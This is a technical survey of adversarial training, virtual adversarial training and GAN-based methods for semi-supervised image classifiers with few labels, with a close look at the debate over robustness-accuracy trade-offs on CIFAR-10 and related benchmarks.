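# Adversarial training and generalisation in semi-supervised image classifiers with few labels

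## Semi-supervised classifiers and three methods called adversarial

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes. A semi-supervised classifier learns from a small set of images that people have labelled with their classes and a much larger set of unlabelled images. Three methods for training such classifiers are called "adversarial" because they set the classifier against an opponent during training. In two of them, the opponent is a search for the small change to an image that most alters the classifier's prediction. These two methods are meant to make the classifier stable, so that it gives nearly identical images the same class. Yet researchers have reported that they can make a classifier less accurate, especially when labels are scarce. Why would training for stability reduce accuracy, and why is the loss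 greatest with few labels?

Part of the difficulty is that three different methods are called adversarial: adversarial training, virtual adversarial training (VAT) and classifiers built on generative adversarial networks (GANs). They differ in what the classifier is trained against, how they use labels and what they aim to do, so evidence against one may not apply to the others.

### Learning from a few labels

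In semi-supervised learning, usually about 1 to 10% of the images are labelled, according to *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Ouali, Hudelot and Tami, 2020). Experimenters usually create such a dataset by taking a fully labelled one and removing most of the labels while keeping the images. The usual choice is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes such as cats, ships and lorries. The number of labels they keep is called the label budget. Common budgets on CIFAR-10 are 40, 250 and 4,000 labels, or 4, 25 and 400 per class.

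A classifier generalises well if it is about as accurate on new images as on those it learned from. A large network can fit 40 labelled images perfectly and still be wrong about most others, so with this few labels, accuracy on the labelled images is almost useless as a measure of generalisation, and experimenters measure accuracy on separate test images instead.

Unlabelled images can help only if the data have a suitable structure. The usual premise, called the cluster assumption, is that images form dense groups and that images in the same group mostly share a class. The unlabelled images then show where the groups lie, a few labels indicate each group's class, and the classifier should draw its boundaries through the sparse regions between groups. Ouali and colleagues warn that unlabelled images can make the classifier worse if the assumption fails.

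Two techniques rely on the assumption. In pseudo-labelling, the model assigns a class to an unlabelled image and then trains on that class as if a person had supplied it. Consistency regularisation trains the model to give the same prediction for different versions of an unlabelled image, such as the original and a shifted copy, so it encourages stability even without an adversary.

*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) combines the two techniques and has become the usual reference method. The model first classifies a mildly altered copy of an unlabelled image, flipped or shifted by a few pixels. If it gives some class a probability of at least 0.95, that class becomes the pseudo-label. Training then pushes the model's prediction on a heavily distorted copy of the image towards the pseudo-label, while also minimising the ordinary loss on the labelled images.

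With randomly chosen distortions, FixMatch had a test error on CIFAR-10 of 13.81% at 40 labels, 5.07% at 250 and 4.26% at 4,000. Pseudo-labelling alone had an error of 49.78% at 250 labels and 16.09% at 4,000, so FixMatch's advantage is much larger when labels are scarce. The choice of labelled images also matters far more with few labels. Across five draws, the standard deviation of the error was 3.37 points at 40 labels and 0.05 at 4,000. A rerun of FixMatch in *RSI-Atlas* (2026) reached 92.99% accuracy with 40 labels, while Mean Teacher, an older consistency method in which a running average of the network supplies the targets, reached 23.88%. In *RegMixMatch*, Han, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built on FixMatch by also using the images on which the model is unsure, and they report better results than earlier methods in most of their tests. Because FixMatch does well with 40 labels, an adversarial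 method's poor result at 40 labels cannot be explained by the task being impossible.

Label budgets are comparable only between networks with the same prior training. *SemiOccam* (Yann, Zhang and Xing, 2025) reports more than 95% accuracy on two of three data sets with four labels per class, using features from a large network already trained on other images. Learning from forty labels is a different problem for a network that starts from random weights.

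The weak point of pseudo-labelling is confirmation bias, in which a wrong pseudo-label trains the model to repeat its mistake. The confidence threshold in FixMatch guards against this, but imperfectly. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* that the threshold mostly discards images near the class boundaries, where the model has most to learn. They still use FixMatch as one of their five base methods.

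*Decoupled Optimization for Teacher-Student Semi-Supervised Learning via a Pioneer Student* (Han, Wei and colleagues, October 2026) shows how a demand for stability can worsen this bias. Han, Wei and colleagues trained FreeMatch, a descendant of FixMatch with a self-adjusting threshold, on the hundred-class data set CIFAR-100 with two labels per class. When they raised the random distortions from moderate to strong, test accuracy fell from 78.46% to 76.27%, and pseudo-label accuracy fell from 77.92% to 75.25%. They then trained a fresh model under the strong distortions, using pseudo-labels saved from the moderate run, and it reached 78.80%, the highest test accuracy of the three. The network could therefore learn well under strong distortions, and the harm came through the pseudo-labels it produced during training. The differences are only a couple of points on one data set, and the distortions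 were random rather than adversarial, but the result is a first clue to the opening question.

### Standard and robust error

Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for an image and $y$ for its true class. Standard error is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier gets wrong. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, write it as a probability over images drawn from the same source as the data:

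$$\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{std}}(f) = \Pr\big(f(x) \neq y\big).$$

Robust error counts an image as wrong if any allowed change to it produces a wrong class:

$$\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f) = \Pr\big(\exists\, x' \in B_\epsilon(x) : f(x') \neq y\big), \qquad B_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}.$$

The set $B_\epsilon(x)$ contains every image that differs from $x$ by at most the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ in each colour value of each pixel. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Standard accuracy and robust accuracy are one minus the corresponding errors. Robust error cannot be lower than standard error, because $x$ belongs to $B_\epsilon(x)$.

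The definition compares $f(x')$ with the class of the original image. This comparison is fair only if the perturbation is consistent, meaning that it doesn't change the true class. If colour values range from 0 to 1, no classifier can be robust to a budget above 0.5, because an attacker can then turn every image into the same uniform grey.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so nobody can check every image in $B_\epsilon(x)$. Experimenters instead run an attack, which searches for a perturbation that causes a misclassification, and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. Published robust accuracies for ordinary networks are therefore upper bounds on the true values. Carmon and colleagues list one model's robust accuracy as 57.4%, but it fell to 52.9% on a tenth of the test set when the attack had 1,000 restarts.

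### Adversarial training

The idea of training on perturbed images is as old as the discovery that tiny perturbations fool neural networks. Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, trace it from early mixtures of clean and perturbed images to the form that is now standard, which comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. With $\theta$ for the network's parameters, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction departs from the label, the objective is

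$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the perturbation that maximises the current network's loss on the true label. The outer minimisation trains the network by adjusting its parameters to make this worst-case loss small. Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives standard training.

The inner search has no exact solution for a neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient steps. For each image in a batch:

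1. Start from a random point in $B_\epsilon(x)$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the colour values. Its signs show, for each value, whether brightening or darkening raises the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project back: clip any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then update the network's parameters on the image that results, with the true label.

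In symbols, one round of steps 2 to 4 is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big),$$

where $\Pi$ is the projection. For CIFAR-10 they trained with 7 steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the 0 to 255 scale.

This was not guaranteed to work, because the loss has many separate local maxima inside $B_\epsilon(x)$. To check whether the search was missing much higher ones, they restarted it 100,000 times from random points around individual images. The maxima lay far apart but had nearly equal loss, with no outliers. The earlier method of taking a single large step needed less computation but was not enough at larger $\epsilon$, where networks overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations it produced and remained vulnerable to the multi-step attack.

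Their wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% standard accuracy after standard training. After adversarial training, its standard accuracy was 87.3%, and its accuracy under a 20-step attack was 45.8%. Training used all 50,000 labels, so adversarial training can reduce standard accuracy by about eight points even when labels are not scarce. Small networks trained against the strong attack sometimes predicted one fixed class for every image, though standard training of the same networks gave accurate classifiers.

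### The part of robust error that needs no labels

The objective above needs the true label of every image, which seems to rule out unlabelled data. A short argument shows that much of the work can do without it. Define susceptibility as the share of images whose predicted class some allowed perturbation changes, whatever the true class:

$$\mathrm{sus}(f) = \Pr\big(\exists\, x' \in B_\epsilon(x) : f(x') \neq f(x)\big).$$

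Suppose an image counts towards robust error, so that some $x'$ in $B_\epsilon(x)$ has $f(x') \neq y$. Either the classifier already gets the unmodified image wrong, or it gets it right, in which case $f(x) = y$ and the perturbation has changed the prediction. The two cases cannot overlap, so

$$\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f) = \mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{std}}(f) + \Pr\big(f(x) = y \text{ and } \exists\, x' \in B_\epsilon(x) : f(x') \neq f(x)\big).$$

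Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the last term the boundary error. It covers only images that the classifier gets right. Dropping that condition can only enlarge it, and what remains is susceptibility:

$$\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f) \le \mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{std}}(f) + \mathrm{sus}(f).$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $y$, so anyone with enough unlabelled images can estimate the second and train to reduce it. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) built a training method on this bound in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, and note that the second term is usually larger. The figures of Mądry and colleagues support this. Of a robust error of 54.2%, standard error accounts for 12.7 points, and images that the network misclassified only after the attack changed them account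 for the other 41.5.

Those proportions are for a network trained with 50,000 labels. With fewer labels, the first term grows and the guarantee on it weakens. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) prove a bound for two classes. With probability at least $1-\delta$ (here $\delta$ is a chance of failure), robust error is at most susceptibility, plus the error on the $n$ labelled images, plus a term for the flexibility of the family of classifiers, plus $3\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/2n}$. At 95% confidence, the last term alone is about 0.06 for 4,000 labels, 0.26 for 250 and 0.64 for 40. Random guessing between two classes gives an error of 0.5, so with 40 labels the bound doesn't guarantee better than chance. Real classifiers do much better than such worst-case bounds, as FixMatch shows, but the calculation illustrates that unlimited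 unlabelled images can give a precise estimate of susceptibility without giving a useful bound on standard error.

To train on the bound, one has to replace its yes-or-no counts by quantities with useful gradients. Zhang and colleagues did this in TRADES, a loss that many later robust methods adopted. In the form that Carmon and colleagues use, with $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ for the probabilities that the network gives to the classes, it is

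$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on labelled images and is a proxy for standard error. The second term is a proxy for susceptibility and penalises the largest change in prediction within the budget. It measures that change with $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. The search for $x'$ again uses projected gradients, but maximises the divergence instead of the loss on the label. It has to start slightly away from $x$, because the gradient of the divergence is zero at $x$ and gives no direction to search. For two classes, Zhang and colleagues prove that a loss of this form bounds how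 far robust error exceeds the best achievable standard error. They describe the extension to more classes as a heuristic.

The weight $\beta$ controls the trade-off between robust and standard accuracy. On fully labelled CIFAR-10, increasing it from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy from 26.53% to 50.64% and lowered standard accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%.

With few labels, training computes the first term on the labelled images and the second on all images. The second term ties the prediction on each perturbed image to the prediction on the original, whether or not that prediction is correct. Bai and colleagues note this weakness even for labelled data. A classifier that gives every image the same class has a susceptibility of zero but, on ten equally common classes, a standard error of 90%. Only the labelled images steer training away from such solutions, and a large network can classify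 40 of them correctly while giving many other images wrong predictions that don't change under perturbation.

### Three adversaries

The second term of TRADES closely resembles VAT, which Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) presented in *Virtual Adversarial Training*. VAT penalises the change in a model's own prediction under the small perturbation that changes it most. Uesato and colleagues use the same loss for robustness, which they say requires a strong multi-step attack, whereas VAT uses only a one-step approximation to the search for the perturbation because it aims mainly at standard accuracy. A GAN-based classifier trains together with a generator of artificial images and a network trained to distinguish real images from generated ones, and uses no perturbation.

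| | Adversarial training | Virtual adversarial training | GAN-based classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is perturbed or generated | A real image, within the budget | A real image, within a small budget | Whole new images |
| Who the adversary is | A search for the perturbation that most raises the loss on the true label | A search for the perturbation that most changes the model's own prediction | A generator network, opposed to a network that separates real images from generated ones |
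| Labels | Needed for every image in the original form; TRADES needs them only for its first term | Not needed for the adversarial term; a few to learn the classes | Not needed for the contest with the generator; a few to learn the classes |
| Meant to improve | Robust accuracy | Standard accuracy | Standard accuracy |

"Adversarial methods underperform with few labels" therefore means something different in each column. For adversarial training, it may mean that robust accuracy stays low because robustness takes more data, or that standard accuracy is lower than standard training would reach with the same labels. VAT is usually compared with other semi-supervised methods at the same label budget. At 40 labels, it can be much less accurate than FixMatch and still more accurate than a network that ignores the unlabelled images. Miyato and colleagues give a reason to expect VAT to have trouble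 with few labels, since they justify using the model's prediction in place of the missing label by saying that the two will be close when there are many labelled images. GAN-based classifiers are compared with the same semi-supervised methods, but their difficulties may come from the generator, which Miyato and colleagues say often needs careful tuning.

A classifier can also have high standard accuracy and no robust accuracy. Carmon and colleagues retrained a standard classifier, in the standard way, on the 50,000 labelled images in CIFAR-10 and 500,000 extra images with pseudo-labels. It reached 96.4% standard accuracy but 0% under attack. Robust self-training, which uses a standard model to pseudo-label the extra images and then trains a robust model, reached 89.7% standard accuracy and 62.5% robust accuracy with the same images. Standard error sets a lower limit on robust error, but robust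 accuracy can fall to zero without any loss of standard accuracy.

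## Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Mądry and colleagues lost about eight points of standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they trained for robustness, even with every label available. If every robust classifier must lose some accuracy, part of the loss in semi-supervised training is unrelated to scarce labels, and no number of unlabelled images will recover it. If a classifier could be both accurate and robust, the loss comes from the data, the network or the training procedure, and researchers may be able to reduce it.

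### The size of the loss in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests published models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, and also records the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has produced. In April 2026 its CIFAR-10 table, for a budget of 8/255, included these models:

| Model | Images added to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
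| Standard training | None | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Most robust model without added images | None | 86.10% | 58.09% |
| Robust self-training by Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Most robust model overall | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The most robust model is only 1.1 points less accurate on unmodified images than the standard one. This comparison understates the loss in accuracy, because the standard model is a smaller network trained without added images. The difference is 2.7 points when compared with Carmon and colleagues' standard classifier, which was trained with added images and reached 96.4%. Ensembles that mix the predictions of a standard and a robust network do slightly better on unmodified images, at about 95.2%, with 68 to 70% robust accuracy.

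Robust accuracy still has much room to improve. The best model has a robust error of 26.3%, and 20 points of that come from images it classifies correctly until an attack changes them. On CIFAR-100, the most robust model on RobustBench has 75.22% standard accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy.

The loss of standard accuracy also depends on the budget. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, trained networks on a subset of the classes in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They used a budget of 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a sixth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Standard training gave 93.47% standard and 7.89% robust accuracy. Adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by about three points, to 90.33%, and raised robust accuracy by about 74 points, to 82.25%.

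Some of the standard accuracy lost in adversarial training appears to bring no gain in robustness. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked at training images that a network classifies correctly but misclassifies under perturbations of only a tenth of the usual budget. When they weakened the perturbations on these images alone, robust accuracy hardly changed, and a suitably small perturbation improved standard accuracy. Weakening the perturbations on all the other images badly damaged robustness. They built a training method on this finding, with an added penalty that makes predictions vary smoothly between perturbed copies of an image. On CIFAR-10, it raised a small network from 82.92% standard and 46.74% robust accuracy to 83.69% and 47.94%. A larger network went from 87.49% and 50.96% to 87.54% and 51.76%. These gains are small and leave most of the accuracy loss in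 place, and the larger network's gain in standard accuracy is well within the variation between runs.

### An example in which the loss is unavoidable

The best-known argument that robustness must cost accuracy comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. It rests on four premises:

1. Besides a few strong features, the data contain many weak ones, each barely related to the class but together almost decisive.
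2. A perturbation within the budget can reverse all the weak features at once.
3. The strong features alone misclassify some examples.
4. The perturbation is consistent, even though the weak features now point to another class.

To gain the last few percentage points of standard accuracy, a classifier has to rely on weakly predictive features, and an attacker who controls those features can then control its predictions.

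Their example has two equally common classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, one strong feature $x_1$ and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } 0.95 \\ -y & \text{with probability } 0.05 \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

Each weak feature is normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $y = \pm 1$ is the class. With $d = 10{,}000$ weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the class only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side. Its sign matches the class 99.87% of the time, much more often than the strong feature does.

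An attacker who can change every feature by up to $\epsilon = 2\eta = 0.06$ cannot flip the strong feature, which is either +1 or −1. But subtracting $0.06y$ from each weak feature moves its mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and the average of the weak features then predicts the right label only 0.13% of the time.

No rule for combining the features can avoid this. Suppose an input's strong feature points to +1 while its weak features follow the pattern of class −1. It could be an unperturbed example of class −1, 5% of which have a wrong strong feature, or an attacked example of class +1, 95% of which have a correct one. The attack gives the weak features of class +1 exactly the distribution found in class −1, so the classifier cannot tell the two groups apart.

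Suppose it answers +1 on a share $u$ of these inputs. This loses $0.05u$ of standard accuracy on class −1 and gains $0.95u$ of robust accuracy on class +1. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy has only 0.01 to lose, so $u$ can be at most 0.2, and robust accuracy at most $0.95 \times 0.2 = 19\%$. Spending the permitted errors on inputs where all the features point to −1 would be a worse bargain, since each 0.95 lost there gains only 0.05. The same reasoning holds with the classes exchanged. In general, with $p$ for the reliability of the strong feature and $\delta$ for the standard error,

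$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

For $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19. A classifier with 96% standard accuracy can therefore have at most 76% robust accuracy, while one with 95% standard accuracy can reach 95% robust accuracy by using only the strong feature. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that, with slightly stronger weak features ($\eta \ge 4/\sqrt{d}$), a standard linear classifier trained on the whole distribution has more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, whereas adversarial training gives 95% for both.

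The derivation does not limit the form of the classifier or the number of training examples. If images satisfied all four premises, more data and larger networks would not remove the loss of accuracy.

For evidence that real images resemble the example, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the class, while the robust one gave no weight to pixels whose relation to the class fell below a threshold. They also got a robust classifier without adversarial training by restricting a standard one to the strongly related pixels. Adding more pixels raised its standard accuracy but lowered its robustness. This supports the premise about weak features, at least for linear classifiers on digits. It doesn't establish that the strong features of photographs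 are less than 100% reliable, and the cap depends on that premise too.

### How far apart the classes lie

Yang and colleagues dispute that premise for images. If images of different classes are always far enough apart, no small perturbation can move an image of one class to a point that an image of another class could occupy, so some classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

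They measured the distance from each training image, and then from each test image, to the nearest training image of another class. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one colour value.

| Data set | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
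| Subset of ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The figures for SVHN and ImageNet leave out a handful of duplicated or very noisy images. On CIFAR-10, even the closest pair of training images from different classes differ by 54 steps out of 255 in at least one colour value. Changing both images by up to 8 steps per colour value therefore could not make them identical.

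Suppose that any two possible images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. Then a classifier that assigns each input to the class containing the nearest possible image is correct on every unmodified image and stays correct under any perturbation smaller than $r$. An unmodified image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other, so after such a perturbation it is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from the others. For CIFAR-10, the separation of 0.212 gives $r = 0.106$, more than three times the usual perturbation budget.

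The argument is weakest where it moves from images in a data set to all possible images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem concerns all possible images, while their measurements cover only those in data sets. But they argue that close pairs must be rare if none appear in the test set, and conclude that the trade-off is "not intrinsic". They add that the example of Tsipras and colleagues isn't separated in this way, since normally distributed features can take any value.

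A finite sample from that example would nonetheless pass their test. In a sample of 50,000 points with 10,000 weak features each, there are so many noisy features that any two points differ a lot in at least one of them. A short calculation shows that even the closest pair from opposite classes is more than 4 apart. This is about 70 times the 0.06 perturbation the attacker needs, yet no classifier with 99% standard accuracy can exceed 19% robust accuracy on new points. The separation guarantees only that a classifier could be accurate and robust on the 50,000 points themselves, for instance by memorising them. The distances on CIFAR-10 are compatible with robustness requiring no loss of accuracy, but they don't show that this is the case.

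Even if the accurate and robust classifier exists, training may not find it. The classifier in the proof is built from every possible image of each class. With a finite training set, it would label a new cat image correctly only if that image were closer to some cat image in the set than to every dog image in it, and a minimum distance between cat and dog images doesn't ensure that.

Yang and colleagues' results show a large gap between the classifiers that can exist and those that training produces. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reached 99.84% standard accuracy on the training images and 83.51% on the test images. Under attack, accuracy was about 93% on the training images and 43.51% on the test images. The network could therefore represent a function that was accurate and robust on nearly all the training images, but most of that robustness didn't carry over to new images. Yang and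 colleagues find this odd because requiring smooth predictions in linear classifiers widens margins and improves generalisation.

They tried to narrow the gap with dropout, a general-purpose remedy for poor generalisation that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the robust accuracy of TRADES with $\beta = 6$ from 48.58% to 52.32%, but its standard accuracy only from 84.46% to 84.69%, still nine points below the standard network. Dropout helped more on SVHN, where TRADES with $\beta = 3$ improved from 91.85% to 94.10% in standard accuracy and from 54.37% to 62.41% in robust accuracy. A standard network with dropout reached 96.66% standard accuracy on SVHN, so dropout recovered about half of the loss there, and at least that half was avoidable.

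### Classifiers that are too simple

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, accepts that there is a trade-off but attributes it to the simplicity of the classifier. He assumes that accurate and robust image classifiers exist, because people seem to be examples. Tsipras and colleagues had already questioned this, since people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore.

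Nakkiran's first construction is close to the example above. Each of $n$ features equals $y$ with probability 0.51 and $-y$ with probability 0.49, and the attacker can change each one by up to 0.5. With $n = 40{,}000$, the sum of the features has the right sign more than 99.99% of the time. Its mean is only $800y$, however, and the attacker can shift it by 20,000. Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier fails on at least a fixed share of attacked examples, however many features there are. For classifiers that simply add up a chosen set of features, he also proves a trade-off:

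$$(\text{robust error}) + (\text{standard error})^{\gamma} \ge 1 \quad \text{for some constant } \gamma > 0.$$

As standard error approaches zero, robust error must approach one. The trade-off appears with as few as three features. A classifier that uses one feature has 51% accuracy, both standard and robust. One that adds up three features has 51.5% standard accuracy but 13.3% robust accuracy, because under attack it is right only when all three features are right.

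The unperturbed features in these data are always +1 or −1, so a classifier can round each feature to the nearer of the two before adding them up. Rounding removes the perturbation completely, so robust accuracy equals the original standard accuracy. The trade-off is therefore real among linear classifiers, but adding the rounding step eliminates it. A researcher who had trained only linear classifiers on these data would see a trade-off between accuracy and robustness at every setting and might wrongly attribute it to the data.

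The extra step can take an infeasible amount of computation. In Nakkiran's second construction, one feature gives the label directly, but its signal is so faint that an attacker can erase it. The other features contain the label in scrambled form, and unscrambling it takes computation that grows exponentially with the number of these features. A standard classifier reads the faint feature and is always right when there is no attack. A perfectly robust classifier also exists, but no classifier that runs in a feasible time does noticeably better than guessing under attack.

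Both constructions are artificial, so experiments are needed to tell whether networks for images are too simple. On MNIST, Yang and colleagues trained two networks with the strongest TRADES penalty they tried. The smaller one had 97.54% standard accuracy, compared with 99.20% after standard training. The larger one had 98.73% robust accuracy with no loss of standard accuracy, which was 99.59%, compared with 99.51% after standard training.

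For CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists three networks from one research project, each trained with 100 million synthetic images. From the smallest network to the largest, standard accuracy was 87.35%, 87.50% and 88.74%, and robust accuracy was 58.50%, 63.38% and 66.10%. Robust accuracy was 7.6 points higher in the largest network than in the smallest, and standard accuracy was 1.4 points higher. Under a strict trade-off, standard accuracy would have fallen as robust accuracy rose. Limited capacity therefore explains some of the shortfall in robustness but, in this comparison, little of the loss in standard accuracy.

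### Budgets that change the true class

The premise that perturbations are consistent has received less attention, because it seems to follow from choosing a small budget. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested it in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* by looking for perturbations that change what people see without changing a robust network's prediction.

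Their automated search took an MNIST digit, found the most similar training image of a different digit after small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the altered images, mixed with unmodified digits. The researchers counted an alteration as a success when at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new class.

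| Budget on MNIST | Automated search | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One published network was proved to have a robust accuracy of at least 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 digits altered automatically for that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time, consistent with the proof, but agreed with the human labellers on only 63%. It agreed with them on 12% of the digits altered by hand. The proof is correct, but the definition of robust accuracy counts the original label as correct even when the alteration has turned a 3 into a 5.

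These results also show a limit of measuring separation on a data set. The closest MNIST images from different classes are 0.737 apart, so a budget of 0.3 is less than half that distance, and Yang and colleagues' existence proof would apply if the same separation held for all possible digits. But labellers judged that about a fifth of the automatically altered digits had changed class. These images weren't in the data set, so the classes looked further apart than they are. A classifier that is perfectly robust by the formal definition would misclassify the digits that changed class.

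Perturbations that change an image's true class are an unlikely explanation for the accuracy loss in the standard CIFAR-10 experiments. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images, and perturbations of 32/255 could blend one class into another. Those budgets are about three and four times the usual 8/255. On ImageNet, a perturbation of 16/255 could make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain. These results are good evidence against training for very large budgets on CIFAR-10, but they don't show that 8/255 changes the true class.

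There may be no budget that is exactly right. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found that networks trained with budgets below 0.1 were already worse than an undefended network at detecting real changes of digit. A fixed distance treats a meaningless speckle and a meaningful stroke alike if they are equally large. A distance that always ranked images as people do would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as classifying the images, because it could be used to classify a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

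### What remains with unlimited data

*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, October 2026) gives a general bound on how far robustness can move a classifier. It compares two ways of dividing the input space between two classes. The first is the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest standard error achievable with full knowledge of the distribution, and the second is the classifier with the lowest possible robust error for a budget $\epsilon$. The paper's measure of geometric accuracy is the Hausdorff distance, roughly the furthest that any point of one classifier's region lies from the other's.

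They prove that, within any bounded part of the space, this distance is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and at most a constant times $\epsilon$ if it is smooth. The proof requires the balance between the classes to shift at a definite rate across the boundary, which rules out broad regions where both are equally likely. Under these conditions, a small budget can move the boundary only a little. The increase in standard error is smaller still, because the two classes are almost equally likely near the Bayes boundary, so choosing the less likely one there adds little error. For a smooth boundary, the added error is of order $\epsilon^2$.

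The theorem allows classifiers of any shape. Morris and colleagues contrast this with earlier impossibility results, which they describe as concerning linear or otherwise simple classifiers. That description fits Nakkiran's trade-off but not the 19% cap, which holds for every classifier. The theorem and the cap are still compatible, because the constant in the theorem's bound depends on the distribution, and the budget in the cap's example is large compared with the weak features it reverses.

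The constant also makes the theorem hard to apply to images. In the smooth case, the constant grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 3,072, and 3,072 times 8/255 is about 96, whereas colour values span a range of only 1, so the bound is informative only if the remaining factor is below about 0.01. A version for finite data needs at least $(1/\epsilon)^{1.5d}$ examples in $d$ dimensions, ignoring constants, which for CIFAR-10 is a number with more than 6,900 digits. The theorem establishes that robustness to a small enough budget is possible in principle with little loss of accuracy, but not whether 8/255 is small enough.

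A second paper from October 2026 shows that the cost can persist in quite ordinary data. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studies networks that learn a new two-class task from labelled examples supplied along with the question. The features in each class follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, a matrix that records how noisy they are. With unlimited examples, the best classifiers weight the features by

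$$w_{\mathrm{std}} = \Sigma^{-1}\mu, \qquad w_{\mathrm{rob}} = (\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu,$$

where $\tau$ grows with the budget. Standard classification favours features with little noise, even if the difference between the classes is small. Robust classification trusts them less, because a small perturbation can cancel a small difference.

In one example, one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, another has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01, and the perturbation has total length at most 0.2. The best standard classifier weights the second feature 20 times as heavily as the first and has 98.7% standard and 67% robust accuracy. The best robust classifier weights it only 2.1 times as heavily and has 91.8% standard and 82.5% robust accuracy. Robustness lowers standard accuracy by seven points here even though nothing is estimated from a sample. If both features had the same variance, the two classifiers'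 weights would be proportional and standard accuracy would not fall.

Kumano also trained such networks on pairs of classes from real image collections. On Tiny ImageNet, switching from standard to adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, it lowered standard accuracy by only 3.4 points, less than the spread between runs. These experiments used finite data, so they can't show how much of either loss would remain with unlimited data.

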